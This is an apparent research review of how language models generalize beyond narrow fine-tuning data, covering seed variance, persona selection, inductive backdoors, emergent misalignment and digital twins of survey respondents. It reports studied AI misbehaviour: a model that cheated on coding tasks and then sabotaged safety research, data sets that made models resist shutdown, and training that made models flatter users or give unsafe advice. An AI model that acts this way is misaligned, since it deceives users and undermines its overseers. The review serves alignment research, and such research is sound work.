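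A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a wider spread without retraining BERT from scratch. They fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93% of the time on average.

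McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs that contain the same words in a different order. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, one copy got every answer wrong and the best got 66% right. Since 66% is not much better than guessing, even the best copies had learned only some grammar. In the training data, a sentence that reused another's words usually did follow from it, so a copy could score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that used grammar and those that matched words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that any gradual change from the weights of one kind to those of the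 other raises the error along the way.

These models are long obsolete, and their scores are not evidence of what current systems can do. The comparison still applies to a model of a person, because all 100 copies would have passed the usual check.

Changing the random seed finds only the alternative networks that training happens to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for them deliberately by training several networks at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. In a test on questions about pictures, this produced three networks that gave the same answers to most training and held-out questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

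### Two multiplication tables that mostly agree

In both BERT experiments, nobody knew exactly which rules fit the training data. An experiment with small networks removed that uncertainty by using multiplication tables.

In mathematics, a *group* is a set with a way to combine any two members into a member of the set. One member must leave every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member must have a member that undoes it. When three members are combined in order, the result must be the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. For example, the ways of shuffling a deck of cards form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. A table of the results for every pair describes a group completely.

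Two different groups can have many of the same entries in their tables. For instance, the numbers 0 to 3 can be hours on a four-hour clock, where 3 and 2 make 1. They can also stand for which of two light switches to press, with 0 for neither, 1 for the left, 2 for the right and 3 for both. Pressing both and then the right one leaves only the left one changed, so 3 and 2 again make 1. The two tables agree on 12 of their 16 entries. For the other four, the table below gives the clock's answer first and the switches' second.

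| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

A learner who sees only the 12 shared entries has no evidence about the other four. There are $4^4 = 256$ ways to fill them in, but only two, the clock's and the switches', make a group.

The experimenters did the same with two larger groups of 120 members each. One consisted of all the ways to rearrange five objects. The other combined the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps with a separate two-way switch. Each group's table has 14,400 entries, and the two tables agree on 7,920 of them, or 55%. The experimenters trained 100 networks, which differed only in their starting weights, on exactly those 7,920 entries.

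Earlier work gave some reason to expect success. A small network trained on a random 40% of a single group's table often memorises those entries first and starts to get the rest right much later. This delayed learning is called *grokking*. These 100 networks trained on more than 40% of the table, but the missing entries were exactly the disputed ones.

About 90% of the networks learned neither table. They memorised the shared entries, and their other answers matched no group the experimenters could identify. About 4% learned the table for rearranging five objects, and about 6% learned the other table. With only about ten successes, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance.

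A held-out test would not have revealed this divergence. Every network trained on a random 60% of the shared entries also got the other 40% right.

### How far simplicity predicted the outcome

A network might tend to learn whichever table is simpler. To test this, the experimenters needed more successes, so they trained 10,000 networks on smaller groups. One group was the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and the other was again the even rearrangements combined with a switch. This time 93% of the networks learned neither table, 6.5% learned the rearrangements and 0.5% learned the alternative. Most successful networks therefore learned the rearrangements, but about one in fourteen learned the alternative.

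The experimenters measured the complexity of each finished network by its remaining error on the training entries, the overall size of its weights, and its *local learning coefficient*. The coefficient is lower when many small changes to the weights leave the network working as before, and researchers use a low value as a sign of a simpler solution. All three measures were somewhat informative, as networks that learned the more common table tended to have lower values than those that learned the rarer one.

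But many networks with low training error and a low coefficient had learned neither table. They may have found some other simple rule that nobody recognised. The training error and the coefficient also rose and fell together so closely that the experimenters couldn't tell which mattered. They measured both at the end of training, so a low value only describes the solution a network reached, which is less useful than predicting it.

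The experimenters also found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted the networks' preferences in every case. For one pair of groups, whose tables shared 75% of their entries, the networks only ever learned the table in which the order of combination makes no difference, which fits the idea that networks prefer simpler tables. For another pair, which shared 51%, no network learned either table, possibly because some answers were much more common than others in the training entries.

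Training involved no randomness, so the starting weights alone determined each outcome. The experimenters made small changes to the weights at various points during training. In the runs they examined, the outcome became hard to change well before the network's answers to the disputed entries showed which table it would learn.

A network can learn the right table and then lose part of it. The experimenters first taught networks the whole table for rearranging five objects, then continued training them on only the entries it shared with the alternative table. About 7% of the networks came to get some of the other entries wrong, while still getting every shared entry right.

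### What the tables imply for a model of a person

A researcher's writings resemble the shared entries whenever two reasons always lead to the same verdict. If someone trained small networks from scratch on the invented researcher's forty verdicts, some might by chance learn to judge by "has a proof" and others by "explains the mechanism", even though all were trained the same way and fit every verdict. Someone who trained only one network would have no sign that another run could have learned the other reason.

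Many runs might also produce neither of the two candidate rules. Testing the finished model on a single proposal that has a proof but no mechanism wouldn't rule this out.

The 90% figure shouldn't carry over to language models, though. The networks in the experiment were tiny, with a single hidden layer, and they started from random weights, so they had to learn even the idea of a group from the entries. A language model has already been trained on many arguments in which people value proofs or mechanisms, so either rule should be much easier for it to learn than an unnamed mixture. The bias from that earlier training may well lead to the same result each time.

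Bigger and more standard networks can also diverge in this way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules: that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the brackets nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first. Transformers trained on the same data learned different rules for such strings. But these transformers also started from random weights.

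### Chance in the training of language models

Pretraining a language model on a large body of text and fine-tuning it afterwards both involve chance. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the random seed matters more in pretraining.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on text that gave facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in starting weights and data order, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to work out the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89% of new questions of this kind right, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two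 regions ranged from 7% to 50%.

A low pretraining loss was little help in choosing a good model. Of the 27 models with the lowest losses, only two were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions. Repeating the fine-tuning with 14 seeds changed the results much less than changing the pretraining seed did, except for models already on the borderline. McCoy and colleagues may have found such a large effect from fine-tuning seeds alone because their BERT was a borderline case for grammar.

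Yang and Park took two models that did badly on mixed questions and trained them to copy the next-token predictions of one that did well. The copies then chose the same next token as the good model 83–84% of the time, up from 81%, but they still scored only about 7% on mixed questions. When Yang and Park instead trained them to copy the good model's internal representation of the text, their score rose to about 28%. So matching its outputs more closely didn't make the copies extend what they knew in the same way. These are small networks in an artificial world, but a person-model also has to learn from outputs alone, because nobody can train it on the person's internal representations.

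Seeds also matter in ordinary language models, at least small ones. Yang and Park took two sizes of a model called Pythia, with ten versions of each that differed only in their pretraining seeds, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which country a person's city is in, scores ranged from 21% to 32% for versions with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for versions with 410 million. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion weights each and found that which harmful requests a model failed to refuse depended far more on its pretraining run than on the seed of its later training.

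The fine-tuning seed sometimes has a noticeable effect. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that matched on standard tests of ability, instruction-following and refusal still diverged after identical further training. Two models of a researcher that agree today could therefore disagree after training on the same new essay.

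Chance seems to matter less in larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the final layers of a language model with random weights 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with some multiple-choice exam questions. When the model had half a billion parameters and a tenth of the text came from exams, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% because it never learned the answer format and the other scoring 25% (the level of guessing) or better. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies did about as well as guessing or better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, similarly found that the word predictions of larger models with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

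But Zhao and colleagues' exam questions did show the right format, and the small models sometimes failed to learn it. A larger model learns better from its data, but it can't learn a verdict the data don't contain. If its copies agree on such a verdict, the agreement comes from their shared inductive bias.

Two studies of fine-tuned chat models found much less divergence. Both concern models that learn bad behaviour in one subject and then show it in others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better on other topics, and found none.

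Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared five chat models under many fine-tuning settings. For example, they taught the models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice about home repairs. After a standard transformation, the rates in the two subjects lay close to one straight line for all the models, so one rate largely predicted the other. The fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery.

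These rates are averages over many questions, however. Two models could each give unsafe advice on 30% of home-repair questions, but not the same 30%, and a model of a person has to get the individual answers right. The choice of which layers to update also matters, and no corpus would determine it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updating only a model's last three layers weakened the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects, even when the model had learned the medical advice equally well.

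Most people who build a model of a person start from a single pretrained language model. They can fine-tune it twenty times with different seeds and compare the answers, which takes little compute and will catch some borderline cases. If Yang and Park's result holds for larger models, though, most of the variation comes from pretraining, which all twenty copies share. Their agreement on a new problem would then reflect the language model they started from more than the researcher.

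## What decides how a language model extends a person's writings?

A language model fine-tuned on a researcher's papers has already been pretrained on text by a vast number of other people. The criteria "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism" fit the forty verdicts equally well, but a model trained on those verdicts will still give an answer for a proposal that has only a proof. That answer depends on the model's inductive bias, much of which comes from pretraining.

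### The persona selection model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an account of this bias in *The persona selection model* (February 2026). The account starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict many texts that have people in them. Predicting the next line of a novel takes some grasp of what the characters want and know, and predicting the next post in a forum takes some grasp of who is arguing with whom. A model that predicts well can therefore imitate many personas, including real people, fictional heroes and robots from films.

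On this account, a chatbot is one more persona. A pretrained model given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant continues it with what such an assistant would probably say, so it works as a rough chatbot before any further training. Later training makes this Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, but Anthropic thinks it is still the same kind of character.

We can write the idea with Bayes' rule. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to the character $c$ being the one who speaks. Later training adds examples $D$, each a question $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$. Then

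$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c), \qquad P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c P(c \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

The formula on the left raises the probability of every character who would have given the answers in the training data and lowers the probability of the others ($\propto$ means "is proportional to"). The formula on the right gives the probability of an answer $y$ to a new question $x$ by averaging over what each character would say. The prior here comes from pretraining, and nobody wrote it down.

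Anthropic's main example is a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and also began to sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. To see how that could happen, suppose an honest programmer would submit a given piece of cheating code one time in a hundred and a malicious one would submit it one time in two. Each example then shifts the odds towards the malicious programmer by a factor of 50. Even if pretraining had favoured the honest one by a million to one, four examples would leave the malicious one ahead by about 6 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains a remedy that Anthropic found. When the user's request explicitly asked for cheating, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. Honest and malicious programmers both cheat when asked to, so the example is no longer evidence about which of them is writing.

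Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that persona selection is the full explanation, since training after pretraining might also give a model goals that belong to no character it imitates. It also leaves open whether the account will stay accurate as companies do more of this training, which they already did on a much larger scale in 2025.

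There are signs that training a language model as an assistant also changes how it continues other people's writing. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Claude tends to prefer one of the tasks and avoid the other. It continued the message with the coin landing on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time, even though the user was speaking and nobody had asked what the Assistant wanted. The pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. If a model of a researcher had the same fault, it might predict that experiments come out the way the researcher hopes.

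### Old names for birds

The cleanest test of whether training on a narrow subject favours a whole character is in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples. In each example, the user asked for a species of bird, and the answer was a name that was used in the nineteenth century but no longer is.

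Afterwards the model answered questions that had nothing to do with birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. It gave 38 as the number of US states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A model trained on German names for cities that are now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. When Betley and colleagues compared that model's internal activity before and after training, features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not. They reproduced some of these results on openly available models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

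Their explanation compares three hypotheses about who is answering. Under $H_{\text{modern}}$ the speaker is the usual present-day assistant. Under $H_{\text{old}}$ the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, and under $H_{\text{birds}}$ the speaker is old-fashioned when asked about birds and modern otherwise. A modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic names in a row, so

$$P(D \mid H_{\text{old}}) = P(D \mid H_{\text{birds}}) \gg P(D \mid H_{\text{modern}}).$$

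The data rule out the modern assistant but don't distinguish $H_{\text{old}}$ from $H_{\text{birds}}$, because every question in the data concerns birds. As with "has a proof" and "explains the mechanism", only the prior can separate these rival models. Since the trained model went on to talk about telegraphs, its prior must have favoured the broad character. The narrow rule wasn't hard to learn, because every training prompt asked for a bird species and a model could have memorised that.

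Related work by Turner and colleagues, which Betley and colleagues cite, offers some evidence about why. Turner's group fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and compared models that became harmful in general with models that were harmful only about medicine. For the same performance on the training data, the narrow version had a larger parameter norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights. Fine-tuning tends to penalise larger norms, so training would favour the broad version even though both fit the data equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest running the same test on the bird names.

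The proposed explanation for why the broad version would have a smaller norm is pretraining. GPT-4.1 was probably trained on many texts with nineteenth-century speakers, and none with a speaker who turned Victorian only when asked to name a bird. The fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, which changes a model through a small set of extra weights, so the result had to stay close to what the model could already represent.

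They acknowledge that building this account after seeing the result is a weakness. If the model had stayed modern on subjects other than birds, they could just as easily have said that the prior favoured the narrow rule. They also don't claim to be able to predict whether a model will learn the narrow or the broad rule from a new dataset.

The broad character may also not have been the best guess. Old bird names could come from a present-day enthusiast who collects old bird books and knows that there are fifty states. The enthusiast fits the 208 answers about as well as a Victorian does and isn't grue-like. Perhaps the model's prior favored the Victorian because nineteenth-century writers left far more text with those names in it than modern enthusiasts have.

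Data from other subjects should distinguish $H_{\text{old}}$ from $H_{\text{birds}}$. Suppose the prior favours $H_{\text{old}}$ by 1,000 to 1, and the training set also contains two ordinary present-day answers about geography, each with a probability of 0.9 under $H_{\text{birds}}$ and 0.01 under $H_{\text{old}}$. Together they multiply the odds in favour of $H_{\text{birds}}$ by 8,100, which puts it ahead by about 8 to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so two examples probably won't be enough in practice, but they should still shift the model towards $H_{\text{birds}}$.

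### A model that stopped obeying a language tag

Experiments on a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba show how much a model's generalization can depend on small features of its training data. Each prompt contained an ordinary question, an instruction to respond according to the metadata, and a tag that named a language. Before further training, the model answered in the named language almost every time. The experimenters then trained it on prompts whose tag was always English, with answers in English.

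The rules "answer in the language of the tag" and "answer in English" both fit this training set perfectly. After training, the model answered in English when the experimenters gave it a Spanish tag. It had followed the tag before training, and it stopped even though nothing in the training data contradicted that rule. By the experimenters' measure, the model kept at least 90% of its score on a standard test of knowledge, so this wasn't a general loss of ability.

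They then swapped the languages and trained on Spanish tags with Spanish answers. This time the model kept following the tag and answered in English when the tag asked for English. One possible explanation is that a model that has seen far more English text has a much higher prior on "always English" than on "always Spanish". The experimenters found this rather unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result.

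This outcome is hard to explain if fine-tuning is pure Bayesian updating. Before training, the odds clearly favoured the rule "obey the tag" over the rule "answer in English". English answers to English tags are about equally probable under both rules, so they should have left those odds unchanged. A tiny difference in fit could in principle account for the switch. If "answer in English" gives each training answer a probability only 0.5% higher, a thousand examples multiply its odds by about 150. But it is just as likely that training weakens a habit that the examples don't exercise, whatever the evidence for it. Repetitive fine-tuning data may therefore make a model get a question wrong that it would have got right without any fine-tuning.

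In a further version, choosing each example's tag at random from English, French and German prevented the damage. A model that always answered in English would be wrong about two thirds of the time on this data. The trained model also obeyed a Spanish tag, which it had never seen in training. The only rules that fit the data but failed on Spanish were contrived, such as "obey the tag unless it is Spanish".

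The kind of variety also mattered. The training examples still varied when the tags were English, British English and Scottish English, but the model answered a Spanish tag in some version of English. All three training tags fit the rule "answer in English".

### How far a trait spreads

Predicting which of two rules a model will adopt is hard. Researchers have had more success with an easier question, which is how strongly a trait that a model learned in one subject will show up in another. The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found across five chat models, which had learned to give unsafe advice or to flatter, has this formula:

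$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait in the subject of the training data, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share in another subject. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse, the probit, stretches differences between rates that are both near 0% or both near 100%. The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects.

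In an invented example, two subjects have $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time has $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so the formula predicts a rate of $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%, for the other subject. If the model gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the predicted rate would be 61%.

For a model left out of the fit, the line predicted unsafe advice less reliably than it predicted flattery, and individual models could depart from it. After training on extreme sports, one model had a slope of 0.16 for unsafe medical advice, while the other four had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66.

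Most of the usual training choices changed how much a model learned and how much spread, but didn't change the line relating the two. For one model, the settings for LoRA and for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the line's slope by at most 0.13. These settings can reduce how much spreads, but only by making the model learn less.

Which layers were updated affected how strongly unsafe advice spread to new subjects. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of subjects. But flattery appeared in new subjects about as often as in the subject of the training data, whichever layers they updated.

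No single setting makes a model extend everything it learns, or nothing. Unsafe advice and flattery are very broad traits, which show up in any subject where someone asks for advice. A researcher's preference for explanations over proofs is more specific, and nobody knows whether a model would extend it in the same way.

### Why the subject and form of a question matter

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that narrow training gives a model a new character. They studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on one subject spreads to others. They measured how far each of 822 questions from real chatbot users lay from the training data by comparing the internal activity it produced in the original model, before fine-tuning, with the average activity that the training questions produced. Another model then scored how evil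 the fine-tuned model's answers were.

After harmful training, models gave less evil answers to questions further from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. Li and colleagues chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which somewhat exaggerates the figure, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the overlap between training and test questions in a model's internal activity could help explain how well-behaved its answers were after fine-tuning.

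When Li and colleagues instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance from the training data made no difference. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. This seems a fair criticism of the crudest version of the persona account, in which the model becomes one character on all subjects. It is less damaging to the version with a probability for each character, because the training data could also favour characters who are reckless about health and ordinary about everything else. The persona account would then need to specify which characters exist in the model, in more detail than it does now, before anyone could check it.

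The form of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the form cut the misbehaviour by about half on average, and advice generally produced more of it than code did. The test questions were mostly requests for advice, so the training data that most resembled them had the largest effect.

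The instructions that accompany the training data have a separate effect. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to show four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer or praising a user's wrong solution. They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each model, they compared how often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts.

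Behaviour that the models learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour they learned under a more unusual prompt often stayed with that prompt. To measure how unusual a prompt was, Zhao and colleagues put it in front of 10,000 web texts, averaged the model's internal activity, and compared the result with that of the model's default prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour learned under it was confined to it, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

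They explain this with a default persona, the ordinary assistant, which all the other personas partly share. Training changes the model everywhere if it changes the shared part, but mostly doesn't if it changes only a local persona. To go beyond correlation, they moved a prompt that made the model playful closer to the default, by training the model to give the same answers under that prompt as it would normally give without any system prompt. When the model then learned to praise wrong solutions under the playful prompt, the behavior spread much further to other prompts. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under the others fell from 26 points to 6.

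The default persona also partly persists when the model is instructed to act differently. Before any fine-tuning, one of the models accepted no harmful requests. When a system prompt told it to accept them, it accepted 76%.

### Can anyone tell from the data?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell how a model will extend a corpus by reading the corpus carefully. An automated search found 6,575 small training sets, of about 150 examples each, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. The sets covered eight behaviours, including answering as if in the nineteenth century. One set contained everyday questions with nothing distressing about them, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

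Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the sets to machine-learning researchers, who guessed which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of cases, meaning the set caused the behaviour they named. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, since many sets caused several of the behaviours. A strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of cases, but much of its advantage came from often guessing that the trained model would resist being shut down, which 67% of the sets caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

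The search selected datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so these figures overstate how hard prediction is for an average corpus. They still show that people who train models for a living can read a dataset and miss its main effect on subjects it doesn't cover.

Most of the effects also appeared in other models. Ye and colleagues had found the sets by training a very small model, with 1.7 billion weights, and then tried them on five others with between 1 and 14 billion. Of the sets, 72% raised the same behaviour on all five models. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona, and 53% among the sets that misled all of the AI systems that tried to predict their effect. How a model extends its data therefore depends a good deal on the data, and probably on biases shared by models trained on similar text. But some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the same model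 on the same set again, so chance matters too, as it did in the experiments with different seeds, including Yang and Park's.

### Fine-tuning on a researcher's papers

None of these experiments trained a model on one researcher's papers and asked it about problems the researcher had never faced, so what follows is inference from these experiments' results.

Fine-tuning on papers probably works like fine-tuning on the bird names, but with a more complicated character. Most of what the papers reveal about their author is style, vocabulary and subject, so the characters who write like the researcher will gain the most probability, and the model will pick up their opinions too. On questions the papers don't address, the model is likely to say what similar authors in the pretraining text would say.

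If the invented researcher writes in definitions and theorems, for example, the model would probably lean towards "has a proof", because most authors who write that way presumably care a lot about proofs. This is a sensible guess about a stranger and will often be right, because people resemble their colleagues, but it will fail where this researcher differs from them.

Among authors similar to the person, those who wrote more have more influence on the model, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text. If ten authors with fifty papers each favour proofs and a hundred with one paper each favour mechanisms, the model may well extend the person's writings with proofs.

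If a researcher is famous, the pretraining text already contains their papers, interviews and talks, along with other people's descriptions of them. The model therefore starts with a specific picture of the person, and fine-tuning needs to add less. That picture may include caricatures. If critics have spent years accusing someone of caring only about proofs, the pretraining text may contain the accusation as often as the person's own view.

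The ordinary assistant will probably remain in the mixture as well. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a fine-tuned model keeps some of its default habits even under contrary instructions. If a researcher calls weak proposals worthless, the model may instead call them promising but in need of further work, especially on topics where the corpus has no example of bluntness. The results also suggest that if the model is trained under the instruction "You are Dr. So-and-so", what it learns may appear only under that instruction, which is harmless if every later question uses it. Training under the default prompt would spread the researcher's traits more widely, but the experiments measured spread between prompts, and a trait that appears under every prompt might still not extend to new subjects.

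Papers may be poor training data for this purpose. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two ways of changing a model's views. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed the model's answers to political questions, had smaller effects on less closely related questions, and also changed its behaviour on a separate test for gender bias. Training on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment changed the model's answers to direct questions about those topics, but not its behaviour on other tasks. The comparison is loose, because the subjects differed and the documents presented facts, whereas in a paper the researcher argues for their own views. Still, it suggests that a model trained only on papers could learn to report the researcher's positions without applying them to a new proposal. Reviews, emails and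 recorded discussions are probably better training data for judging new proposals, because in them the researcher responds to something. Li and colleagues' results on form also support this, since what a model learns seems to carry over best to questions that resemble its training data in both form and subject.

A varied corpus should also help more than a long one, just as varied language tags preserved a rule that English tags alone had erased. For a researcher, the equivalent of a French tag is a case where one of two reasons they usually give together holds without the other, or where they apply a familiar principle in an unfamiliar field. Thirty papers in which they praise a proof and a mechanism together are more like thirty English tags. Papers on different topics are not enough if they all follow the same pattern, just as British and Scottish English were not enough.

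A modeller can't always tell which kind of variety a corpus has, but can reduce its repetition. If nine tenths of the papers make the same argument, it may be better to train on only a sample of those papers, plus every review and letter in which the researcher reached an unusual verdict. The model would fit the whole corpus slightly worse, but the rare, informative cases would make up a larger share of its training.

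## How much of a person do current models carry over to new questions?

The old bird names and the language tags didn't come from a particular person, so there was no true answer to check the models against. Other researchers have built models of real people, then asked both the models and the people questions whose answers the models had never seen. Most of these people were survey participants, and most of the models were ordinary language models that received the person's record in the prompt, without further training. Results vary widely and are usually best when the new questions resemble the old ones.

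### Twins of 1,784 survey participants

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies comparing 1,784 Americans with digital twins of them. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. To make each twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and had it answer new questions as that person. The new questions covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

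They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a 1-to-7 scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
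|---|---|---|
| answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy comes from general patterns the language model learned about people. The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014, and 14 facts such as age, income and party were enough to raise it by 0.012. The full record helped the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variation between people.

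Peng and colleagues give an example of how a record can improve the correlation without improving the accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only their demographics, a model might answer 3 for both. Given their full records, it might answer 3 and 5. Those answers are in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings made little difference. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

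### Which errors come from the language model

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic distortions in the twins, and most look like the language model filling gaps in the person's record with its own prior. The clearest case is what they call insufficient individuation. They treat the model's default answer as a prior and the person's record as evidence, and conclude that the prior keeps too much weight. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.175 of the scale from the answer the same model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the person's own answer.

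Twins were closer still, at 0.132, to models given only the person's demographics. Peng and colleagues call this stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example that a twin may answer as an average woman would instead of as one particular woman. Demographic facts narrow down the characters a language model might imitate, and the model apparently fills in the rest with what such characters usually say.

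Two more distortions shifted the twins' answers in the same direction, whoever they represented. The twins trusted other people more than the participants did and were more accepting of hiring algorithms, which Peng and colleagues count as ideological bias. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when the participants got them wrong, an example of what they call hyper-rationality. Errors shared by so many twins are unlikely to come from the individual records.

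Some of them probably come from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on 26 million responses from psychology experiments. Pretrained models predicted people's responses better than the assistants that companies had made from them, and the gap widened in newer generations of the Qwen models. Further training can also help. Fine-tuning a model called Centaur on people's choices in experiments improved its predictions of choices in new experiments. But the twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than the GPT-4.1 twins.

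The cause of the remaining distortion, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias, is less clear. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The model's default answers may be closer to those people's answers, or those people may be easier to predict.

The twins' answers also varied less from person to person than the real answers did, for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues take this as another sign that the prior has too much weight, but low variation isn't necessarily a fault, because a forecaster who knows little about each person should guess close to the average for everyone. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, the best ones vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analyzed the same studies in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and found that the twins' answers typically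 varied about 65% as much. That is too much variation for best guesses, and too little to represent the range of answers different people might give.

### Predicting what sets a person apart

Ahn and colleagues compared language models with a rule that predicts each person will give the average of everyone else's answers to the question. The rule was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets they used, which together cover more than 400,000 people.

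They also measured how well the models predicted what distinguishes one person from another. Let $z_{pi}$ be person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ the model's prediction, and $\bar z_i$ the average human answer. The measure is the squared correlation between the person's departures from the average and the departures that the model predicted:

$$R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}\left(z_{pi} - \bar z_i,\; \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i\right)^2.$$

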